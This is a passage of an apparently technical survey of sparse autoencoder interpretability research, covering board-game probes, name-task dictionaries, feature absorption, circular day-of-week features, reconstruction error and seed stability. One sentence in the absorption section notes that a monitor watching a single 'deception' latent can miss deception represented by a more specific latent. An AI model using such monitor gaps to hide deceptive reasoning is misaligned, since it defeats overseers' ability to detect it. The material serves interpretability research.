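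Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method that uses latents to detect false answers. Its classifier ranked wrong and correct answers properly 77.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for classifiers built from random latents. Changing HalluSAE's latents at the last token shifted the model's preference more than seven times as much as changing random ones, but in 3,650 interventions it corrected only 5 answers and made 9 correct ones wrong. About 95% of the latents HalluSAE used failed the filter for format and topic.

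A latent can thus help detect errors, or strongly affect the output, without causing a wrong answer. These experiments changed only one latent at a time, so they did not test whether groups of latents, like the 55 that Marks and colleagues removed together, could explain errors that single latents do not.

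## Tests where the right features were known, 2024

Researchers studying Pythia and Claude 3 Sonnet could check the latents an SAE had found, but not the features it had missed, because nobody can list all the features an SAE should find in ordinary text. Synthetic data come with such a list, but no network computed those features. In 2024 researchers therefore tested SAEs on real networks doing tasks defined well enough that people could say in advance what the network had to track.

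### Nine board features out of 180

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that takes a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. Its input doesn't include the board, but researchers had found that they could recover the state of the board from its activation vectors with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, using weights learned from labelled examples. The probes work best when they distinguish three states of a square: empty, holding a disc of the player to move, or holding an opponent's disc. Three states for each of the 64 squares give 192 possible board features.

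In March 2024, a researcher used these features as the reference answer in a test of SAEs. They trained a new OthelloGPT and fitted probes to the sixth of its eight layers. For 180 of the 192 features, the probes had an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher value to a random position with the feature than to a random position without it. The other 12 features concern the four central squares, which hold discs from the start. The researcher then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the same layer and counted the features for which a single latent also had an AUROC above 0.9.

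There were only nine such latents, and all of them tracked whether a square was empty. This is easier to compute than ownership, because the network only has to check whether anyone has played on the square, while a disc can change owner many times. The best latent for ownership reached 0.86, and it tracked a corner square, where a disc can never change owner. The count rose to 33 when the researcher used separate encoder and decoder weights and tried earlier layers.

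Some latents that failed the test were still interpretable. One was active when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly active when E2 to E6 did. If such runs are common, the sparsity penalty favours a single latent for the whole run, just as it favours one for "red triangle".

### Chess and Othello boards rebuilt from latents

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used a measure that gives credit for such combinations. They studied the original OthelloGPT, trained on 20 million random games, and a chess model of the same design, trained on 16 million human games. For each model, they trained more than 500 SAEs on the sixth layer, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents each. Their reference answers were statements such as "there is a white knight on f3". There are 768 such statements for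 chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello (two kinds of disc on 64 squares).

Their first measure, coverage, tests whether single latents match single statements. For each statement, they took the highest F1 score of any latent, then averaged these scores across statements.

Their second measure, board reconstruction, tests the latents in combination. On 1,000 games, they listed for each latent the statements that were true at least 95% of the time when it was active. On another 1,000 games, they predicted each board by combining the statements listed for all the active latents, and calculated the F1 score of the prediction.

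Suppose a knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and each of four latents is active in a different 25 of them, perhaps because each also requires a pawn on a particular square. Each latent is active only when the knight is on f3, but it misses 75 of the 100 positions, so its F1 is 0.4. Coverage for the statement "a knight is on f3" is also 0.4, even though the four latents together detect the knight in all 100 positions.

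| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the latents depend on what the models learned. Almost the whole Othello board can be recovered from the latents, although a typical square has no accurate latent of its own. The chess result is less certain, because an appendix reports lower scores for the same board statements, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

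Karvonen and colleagues took the gap between SAEs and probes as a sign that SAEs miss some of the information in the model. Some gap is expected, since the probes learned from labels for exactly these statements. But the gap was much wider for some tactical concepts, such as whether the player to move can give check, where the probe scored 0.93 and the best latent 0.54.

Easy questions can also inflate the scores. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01. Including pieces still on their starting squares would have raised it to 0.52, because few pieces have moved early in a game. One latent had an F1 of 0.96 for whether the player still had a queen, but the best latent from a random model reached 0.93, probably because the move number is a good clue.

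The results "nine out of 180" and "0.95" seem contradictory because they mostly measure different things. The March test required one latent per feature, so it was closer to a measure of coverage, which was only 0.52 for Othello. Karvonen and colleagues also left out empty squares, the only kind that the nine latents recognised.

The training also differed, with the March model making illegal predictions 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original, and using a much smaller SAE. However, another group trained SAEs on the original model and reported results very similar to the first count, so the weaker model is probably not the main reason for that result. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the two methods on OthelloGPT again. It concluded that SAEs are better at revealing features made of several parts and that probes mainly detect what is useful for classification.

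### Supervised dictionaries for names

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the indirect-object task that Cunningham and colleagues had used on Pythia. They studied GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already worked out which variables matter. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the three variables are the recipient (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

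Makelov and colleagues used these variables to build a dictionary without training an SAE. The direction for Mary as recipient is

u(Mary) = (average of x when Mary is the recipient) − (average of x over all sentences)

They computed directions for the other names and for the order of the names in the same way. Each activation vector is roughly the overall average plus three directions. To change the recipient from Mary to Mike, they subtracted u(Mary) and added u(Mike). Suppose the overall average is (1, 1), the average for Mary is (3, 1) and the average for Mike is (1, 4). Then u(Mary) is (2, 0) and u(Mike) is (0, 3), and the edit changes x = (3.2, 0.9) to (1.2, 3.9).

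To judge an edit, they compared its effect with that of copying in the activation vectors from a sentence that really had the new value. The edit and the copying led to the same prediction more than 80% of the time for all three variables, so the supervised dictionary was a demanding standard for SAEs. They trained some SAEs on sentences from the task and others on general web text, and compared both with the dictionary in three ways.

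The approximation test replaced activation vectors with each dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. SAEs trained on the task did clearly worse than the supervised dictionary, and those trained on web text did worse still.

The test of control used an algorithm that removed a few active latents and added a few from the target sentence, choosing those that brought the activation vector closest to the target. The algorithm ignored what the latents meant, so an SAE with unfamiliar latents could still do well. With two to six changes, SAEs trained on the task could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more changes, which often discarded almost the whole reconstruction. These SAEs gave about as much control as SAEs trained on the task whose latent directions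 were random and kept fixed.

Both kinds of SAE did well on interpretability, even though those trained on web text gave little control. Many latents closely matched a particular name or group of names in a particular role, and they were consistent with what Wang and colleagues had found about each attention head.

Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs could miss a variable the model uses. One attention head uses both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and removing either changed the model's preference between them by a similar amount. Yet across a wide range of settings, the SAEs learned latents for many recipients but few for repeated names. The directions for recipients were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank that part of the activation vectors, more latents for repeated names appeared. The SAEs also often split name order, which has only two values, into ten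 or more latents with no clear meaning.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) soon revised their verdict on control in a follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, writing that their original choice of SAEs had been unfair to the method. With better training and a more careful search for settings, edits that exchanged only two SAE latents nearly matched the supervised edits. The best results came from two newer designs, TopK SAEs and gated SAEs. Gated SAEs separate the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its strength. In the version of the paper presented at ICLR under the original title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) call these designs competitive with supervised features. That conclusion applies to SAEs trained on the task itself, a much easier setting than general text.

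Gated SAEs gave better edits than basic ones, although their latents were somewhat less similar to the supervised directions. Edits were less successful when the researchers chose latents by their meaning than when they let the algorithm search.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a likely explanation. They scored latents on how well they capture patterns in the input and on how clearly they affect the output, and found that few latents score highly on both. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. A label based on the text that activates a latent can therefore be accurate yet a poor guide to the latent's effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defends SAEs as steering tools but treats them as linear probes without known labels, which is a more modest claim than that their latents are the network's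 features.

### A latent that is silent on "short"

*A is for Absorption* tested SAEs on spelling, where the right answer is known. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a probe for each letter on the activation vectors and compared it with the best-matching latent in each Gemma Scope SAE. No SAE did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words, while in SAEs with many active latents, they caught more words but were wrong more often.

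In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Another latent, 1085, activates instead on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation vector. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the score of the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent did.

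The researchers called this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one's job. The L1 penalty rewards it for the same reason that it can split base64 into letters and digits. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. The activation vector for "sand" is then s, and the one for "short" is s + h. An SAE can divide the work between its two latents in many ways, which we can describe with a number δ between 0 and 1:

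| Latent | Encoder weights | Direction in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | s − δh | s |
| "short" | √(1 + δ²) × h | (h + δs)/√(1 + δ²) |

On "sand", the activations are 1 and 0. On "short", they are 1 − δ and √(1 + δ²), and the decoder returns (1 − δ)s + h + δs = s + h. The reconstruction is therefore exact for every δ, but the L1 on "short" is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

The L1 is 2 when δ is 0, 1.62 when δ is 0.5, and 1.41 when δ is 1, at which point the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". The proof in *A is for Absorption* allows the dictionary directions to grow longer, so the L1 falls further, from 2 to 1.

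The base64 split left two latents with clear descriptions. In a similar harmless case from the paper, one latent responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Absorption is harder to notice, because latent 6510 still looks like a latent for words starting with S. Someone reading the passages that activate it would have no reason to suspect that it misses "short".

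Simulations with known features confirmed the cause. The researchers made vectors from four features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the latent for the specific feature absorbed the general feature's direction.

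Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent usually stayed active alongside the specific feature, but its activation fell from 1 to about 0.2. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the general latent's activation fell to 0.67 on inputs with both features. Absorption also appeared in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty but limit the number of active latents, so using one latent instead of two lets another be active.

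To measure how common absorption is, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They counted a case only if one other latent had by far the largest ablation effect and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, because this count excludes partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents.

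Because of absorption, a latent for deceptive behaviour may be inactive even when the model is representing deception through a more specific latent, so someone monitoring only the first latent would miss it.

### Whether the network uses the reference features

Researchers chose the reference features in all these tests, so an SAE might fail because it found the variables the network uses instead. Makelov and colleagues compared this risk to "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree". If OthelloGPT computes with runs of discs, for example, an SAE with latents for runs would be correct but could score poorly against a list of single squares. Interventions are better evidence of what the network uses than a probe's accuracy, since a probe can read information that the network ignores.

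In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) edited activation vectors along probe directions, as if the state of a square had changed. The model then predicted legal moves for the edited board with almost no errors. This is good evidence that the model uses directions for single squares, at least at some point in its computation. But researchers who had made such edits at different layers reported that the board directions mattered mostly in the middle of the network, even though probes became more accurate later. Both SAE studies reported their main results for layer 6 of 8, where the model may depend more on combinations of squares that decide whether a move is legal. The defence is plausible for Othello, but neither study tested it by intervening on single latents.

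It is weaker for the indirect-object task. Makelov and colleagues tried another dictionary in which each name and its position formed a single variable, such as "Mary, mentioned first". It could have represented the sentences differently, but its directions reproduced the original three variables. The attention head also depended on the repeated name, so the SAEs' shortage of latents for that name was a real omission. The many latents for name order are harder to judge, because Makelov and colleagues allowed that a two-valued variable might not be part of the best sparse description of the model.

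The spelling study has the most direct evidence against the defence. If the model treated "short" as a special case, latent 1085 might affect the answer through a direction specific to that word. The researchers tested this by removing the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe direction and repeating the ablation. The large effect disappeared, so the model was using the direction that the probe had learned from words starting with S in general, and the SAE had divided that direction between latents. The test covers only prompts that ask for a first letter, and it works only up to layer 17, because attention has moved the letter to the end of the prompt by then.

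### Nested dictionaries and trees

Changing the size or sparsity of an SAE did not eliminate absorption, so researchers later changed how SAEs were trained. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries of increasing size, from the first few latents to the full set. Each dictionary includes the smaller ones and must reconstruct the activation vector on its own.

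This means that absorption raises the loss. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but no room for a "short" latent. On "short", its squared error is 1 if it outputs s and 2 if the "starts with S" latent does not activate. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the squared error on "short", but lowers the L1 penalty by only about 0.06 at α = 0.1.

According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, these SAEs had substantially less absorption than other designs on SAEBench, a set of standard tests, when trained on Gemma-2-2B. They also had less feature splitting and fewer latents that represented combinations of features. But some of their latents were still redundant or hard to interpret, and their training does not ensure that the same latents appear in every run.

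The paper describes a method meant to preserve useful latents from one round of training to the next. The method trains a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents, keeps the small set that contributes most to the model's predictions, and starts again with those latents' encoder weights fixed. After seven rounds, 197 latents had survived the last two selections, so they remained useful when the rest of the SAE changed. This is not evidence that independent training runs would find them, because each round received their encoder weights from the one before.

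Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, built the hierarchy into the SAE. Each specific latent can have a more general parent and can be active only when that parent is. A latent for "short" placed under "starts with S" could therefore never switch it off completely. Partial absorption would still be possible, as would absorption by a latent elsewhere in the tree. Cao and colleagues report that their design matched or exceeded the best existing SAEs on standard tests of absorption and splitting.

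Cao and colleagues also found that two latents can be active together without being parent and child. One latent responded mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but was weakly active on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so under the usual rule a latent for political words counted as its child. They added a requirement that both latents' directions point towards the child's concept, which they estimate with a probe. But the probe is trained using the child latent's activations, so the check can show that two latents fit together, but not that the network organises its variables in the same way.

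## Circular features and unexplained error, 2024

In the tests on board games, names and spelling, every reference feature was either present or absent, so a single direction could represent it. A network might also compute with variables that take two or more numbers to specify, such as a position on a circle. One latent can't represent such a variable, because it has only one direction and one nonnegative activation. In 2024 researchers found such circles in language models. Another study that year found that the part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to rebuild matters more than would be expected from its size.

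### Days of the week in order

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first defined when a feature needs several dimensions. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift the axes to split it into two simpler features that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like two breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way. Knowing how far right a point lies on a circle leaves only two possible heights, so the two coordinates are not independent.

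Engels and colleagues then reasoned that an SAE should represent a circular feature with many latents whose directions lie in the plane of the circle. Two latents could span the plane, but both would usually have to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

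In GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order. In Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. They picked out the three GPT-2 groups by eye, but these also scored well on an automatic measure of irreducibility, ranking 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups. Few other groups were interpretable, and they could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

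### What seven latents leave out

A small calculation shows what is lost when we describe the week one latent at a time. Number the days from Monday = 0 and put day α at the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). Monday is then (1, 0), Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97). "Two days later" is a rotation by two-sevenths of a turn:

(p, q) → (−0.22p − 0.97q, 0.97p − 0.22q)

This takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday, with no special rule for the end of the week.

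An SAE can reconstruct the seven points exactly with seven latents whose directions are those points. Each row of encoder weights is 2.66 times the latent's direction, with an offset of −1.66. For the Monday point, the Monday latent's activation is 2.66 − 1.66 = 1. Before ReLU, the Tuesday and Sunday latents are just below zero and the others are lower still, so ReLU sets them all to zero. The reconstruction is exact, with an L0 and an L1 of 1. No dictionary can do better, because the L1 of an exact code is never smaller than the length of the vector.

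Every latent in this SAE has a perfect description, but the code does not preserve the order of the week. It represents each day as a single 1 in a different position, so every pair of days is equally far apart, whereas on the circle Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday. With the code, "two days later" has to be stored as seven separate facts, and covering every interval from one to seven days takes 49. On the circle, adding angles works for every interval.

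The order of the days of the week is preserved only in the dictionary's directions. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argued that giving someone those directions as an unexplained table of numbers is no better than giving them the network's weights. The order also matters to the model's output. According to Goodfire's *Manifold Steering*, when Llama-3.1 8B answers "Monday", it gives Sunday and Tuesday higher probabilities than Thursday.

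### Whether the model uses the circle

Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 even though it also has circles for weekdays and months, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

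In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear probe that maps the activation vector for the day or month in the question to its point on the circle. They then moved that point to a different day or month and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a question about the new day or month. The circle is therefore enough for the model to identify the day or month in the question. Because the researchers averaged out everything else, the experiment doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the circle.

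They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and concluded that the model uses the angle to determine the day. The plane found by grouping latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task. After they changed the day at layer 8, the new answer outscored the old one by an average of 2.01 with the SAE plane and 2.58 with the fitted one. When they reused the two planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still produced a lead of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. The group of latents had therefore captured something the model uses that no single latent had captured.

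Engels and colleagues took this as evidence that circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, have since cast doubt on that for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. When asked what month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 instead of performing a rotation, and later layers convert 14 into February.

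The evidence comes from swapping parts of activation vectors between questions. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The researchers could not reliably find a circle of months or days at the last token of the question, where the addition takes place, until several layers after the sum.

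The rotation above therefore describes the week correctly, but not how this model does arithmetic. This still doesn't support the view that features are single directions, because the model stores the sum on circles too, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Only 28 neurons in one layer compute these sums, and the model uses the same ones for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

### Errors that matter more than noise

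If a network uses units that an SAE represents badly, some of what it uses should end up in the reconstruction error. *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compared the effect of this error with that of random noise. Gurnee replaced each activation vector x in GPT-2 small with either its SAE reconstruction x̂ or a random point at the same distance from x. Both replacements have the same squared error, so they are equally good by the measure of reconstruction used to train the SAE.

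Across the layers of the residual stream, the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, as measured by KL divergence. For SAEs trained on the attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Shortening x to the length of x̂ without changing its direction had almost no effect, so shrinkage did not cause the gap. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the vector for a single token, so a build-up of errors across tokens did not cause it either. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as random noise, while others did far more. The damage was no worse for rare tokens than for common ones.

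Gurnee suggested several explanations. The SAEs might be undertrained, or GPT-2 might be unusual. The SAEs might leave out features that are active on most tokens, such as a token's position in the text, which takes about 20 dimensions to represent in GPT-2. Some features might not be linear. Random noise might also be too easy a comparison. If a model doesn't use half of its dimensions, half of the squared random error has no effect on its output.

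A commenter thought the result might be a good sign for SAEs. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 entries, so a random error of length 1 typically changes a vector's component along any one direction by only about 0.04, which later layers may filter out as interference. But if an SAE has learned the right directions and gets one activation wrong by 1, the whole error falls on a variable the model uses. Gurnee replied that SAE errors should then be consistently harmful, not just harmful on some tokens.

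This reply could explain why an SAE with good directions makes damaging errors, but those errors still remove information the model needs. Marks and colleagues found the same when they deleted the error nodes from their circuits.

As with Anthropic's one-layer transformer, the share of the loss recovered can make the damage look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2, rises to 3 with the SAE inserted, and would be 13 if the residual stream were set to zero. The SAE has "recovered" (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 91% of the loss, although a rise from 2 to 3 is enormous for a language model. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Bushnaq therefore asked how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. In the best result Bushnaq knew of, GPT-4 with OpenAI's SAE inserted performed like a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's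 computing power.

Later in 2024, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examined what the error contains. A linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. The part of the error that a linear function could not predict seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the predictable part, and SAEs trained on it did worse. The paper proposes that SAEs introduce some of the error themselves, in which case enlarging the dictionary may not remove all of it.

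### Giraffes and fifty variables

Even an SAE with no reconstruction error could have latents that differ from the features the network uses. In an earlier forum discussion, Bushnaq imagined a transformer that draws animals. Its first thirty layers convert a request such as "draw me a giraffe" into fifty numbers for properties like size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers alone.

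An SAE trained on the later layers would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the drawing layers have no variable for giraffes. If we set the fifty numbers to suitable values, the drawing layers would draw a unicorn even if the training data contained none, and a list of animal latents would not explain how.

The sparsity penalty causes this, as it did with the red triangle. If an animal has all fifty properties at strength 1, along perpendicular directions of length one, a code with one latent per property has an L1 norm of 50. A code with a single latent for the whole animal has an L1 norm of √50, or about 7.1.

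The best reply in the discussion was that the imagined network has only one task, whereas a language model has a huge number and does roughly one at a time. All of these tasks have to share one dictionary. An SAE with 16,000 latents could have 1,000 for each of 16 tasks or 50 for each of 320. It may therefore learn the fifty properties, because separate latents for every animal would leave no room for other subjects.

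This is a good reason to think that SAEs work better on language models than on the animal-drawing network, but it depends on latents being scarce. The pressure to use the fifty properties weakens as dictionaries grow, so the reply is not a reason to trust the very large dictionaries that researchers built to find rare features.

Bushnaq later gave a version in which the network uses both sets of variables. A thousand animals are represented in a fifty-dimensional space, with one dimension for each property. Some parts of the network read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read "size", which also applies to houses and economies. The activation vector equals both the sum of its animal terms and the sum of its property terms, so a dictionary that included both sets at full strength would return twice the vector. Halving every activation fixes the reconstruction,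 but then the latents no longer equal the quantities the network reads.

A critic replied that the animals in this example are only combinations of properties, so the properties are the real units. The critic added that a network would have a separate direction for "elephant" if it needed to represent an elephant with any properties at all. Bushnaq answered that the "elephant" direction is still special because parts of the network read it, and that describing the network by properties alone would turn each lookup into fifty tangled connections. The example shows that features can be linear and one-dimensional without forming a dictionary. Whether language models are built this way is an open question, though Bushnaq guessed that they often are.

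### Knowledge without a feature

Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* goes further and questions whether everything a network knows must have its own variable. Anthropic's researchers had found no latent for some London boroughs and inferred that Claude 3 Sonnet contains many undiscovered features. That inference holds only if a network must have a direction for each thing it knows.

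Smith's alternative is tacit representation, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system behaves as if it knows something without storing it anywhere in particular. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched through many possible continuations. The program must represent its choice somewhere but need not contain a variable for the reason. An animal can also pursue the goal of leaving descendants through many separate habits, none of which represents that goal. If a language model had goals of this kind, a complete list of its features might not reveal them.

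Smith also pointed out that a variable can matter inside a computation without matching anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but someone who saw only the inputs on which the counter was high might never work out what it does. Even when a latent has a clear label, such as "Arabic", the label doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic.

One reader defended the idea that features are directions by arguing that networks have to make decisions. If a layer combines several pieces of information and must also decide something about one of them, a direction is the natural way to keep that piece separate. Smith accepted that there are theoretical arguments for directions, but found the many examples of directions with robust effects even more persuasive. These examples support the weak hypothesis, that many features are directions.

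AlphaZero is also a less direct example than it appears, because its search is a program that runs alongside the neural network. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and used the example only to show that tacit representation is possible. Another reader asked how anyone could tell a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't understand. Smith suggested looking for structures that the network clearly uses but that don't fit the one-direction model, and cited the circular features found by Engels and colleagues. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title would have been better with "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong".

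### The shapes an encoder can detect

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that whether an SAE can find a shape such as a circle depends on its encoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary.

Suppose three groups of activation vectors lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along the same line. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, and any boundary that puts the middle group on that side also puts at least one of the others there, so no ReLU latent can detect the middle group alone. The seven days don't have this problem, because a straight line can separate each one from the other six.

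In a TopK SAE, only the k latents with the largest activations stay active on each input, so each latent tends to cover a wedge of directions. If k is 2, the SAE can't accurately reconstruct a concept that varies in five dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to how close a vector is to a learned point. It can use more latents for some inputs than for others. On artificial clusters that a flat boundary could not separate, its latents matched the clusters much better than ReLU and JumpReLU latents did. They concluded that there may be no single best design for all data. This is a problem for the view that latents are the network's features, because changing the encoder can change which concepts appear while the network stays the same.

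Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked how SAEs represent curved sets of activation vectors, which they call manifolds, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. In "compact capture", a small fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole curve, and their activations change smoothly along it. In "tiling", different latents cover different stretches of the curve, as the seven day-of-the-week latents do.

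The L1 penalty favours tiling the circle with one latent per day. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart could reconstruct all seven days exactly, but we calculate that their activations would have an average L1 norm of 1.64, compared with 1 for seven separate latents.

Bhalla and colleagues tested both outcomes on artificial data made from known curves and surfaces. Compact capture was best when about four latents were active per input. The SAE broke the shapes into pieces when fewer were active. When many more were active, it represented the shapes through shifting sets of overlapping latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. SAEs trained on language models mostly gave a diluted mixture of capture and tiling, so a good reconstruction can preserve a circle even when no single latent shows it.

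This could explain why steering with single latents often works badly. If we set the Tuesday latent to 1 while the Monday latent is at 1, the result points halfway between the two days and lies 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Steering along the curve worked better. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly.

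Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shapes in the artificial data by looking for latents that tend to be active together or tend not to be. Looking for latents with similar directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, was not always enough. Bhalla and colleagues attribute many of the disappointing results with SAEs to researchers interpreting latents one at a time. On this view, SAEs can still be used to find a network's features, but an individual latent is not necessarily a feature.

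Newer methods learn groups of directions from the start. A group can hold a whole circle, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, cite evidence that known factors in artificial data can still split across groups. They used labelled objects in photographs to guide the training of groups on an image model, and compared the results with a version that used the same labels without their method of initialising and weighting the guidance. An AI reviewer that didn't know which method had produced which group judged that 93.4% of image pairs from their groups shared a specific meaning, compared with 67.9% for the comparison version. The advantage was smaller for categories left out of the guidance, where the best single group detected 66.1% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59.2%.

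## Repeat runs, random baselines and altered inputs, 2025 and 2026

If training an SAE uncovers a network's features, training another on the same data should uncover the same ones. Few early studies checked this. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several SAEs on the same activation vectors in the same order, changing only the seed, which determines an SAE's random starting weights.

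### Matching latents across seeds

Because the order of latents is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose first paired the latents of the two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Suppose latent A in the first SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with latent P in the second and 0.8 with latent Q, while latent B has 0.85 with P and 0.1 with Q. Pairing A with P would leave B with Q, for an average of 0.5. The algorithm therefore pairs A with Q and B with P, for an average of 0.825.

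They ran the algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the dictionary's directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared only 30% of them. Two trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight.

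These shares are low even though the threshold is generous. A latent for red triangles has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a latent for red, so the two could count as a match. We could even match every latent in a dictionary of colours and shapes to one in a dictionary of their combinations, by pairing red with red triangle, triangle with blue triangle, blue with blue square, and square with red square. A low share at this threshold is therefore good evidence that two dictionaries differ, but a high share is weaker evidence that they agree.

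The unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but many were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

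Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token lowered the fraction of latents shared between runs, while longer training raised it. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty shared more latents across runs than TopK SAEs did. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with a sparsity penalty and found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. As the red triangle showed, however, separate runs can also learn the same wrong latents.

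SAEs can also resemble each other because they started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same seed, which may partly explain the similarities between them.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Anthropic's first account of feature splitting suggested that larger dictionaries mainly divide up the latents of smaller ones. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between SAEs, which they called stitching. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one should reduce the smaller SAE's reconstruction error if the latent represents something the smaller SAE lacks. If the smaller SAE already represents the same thing, adding the latent counts it twice and the error should rise.

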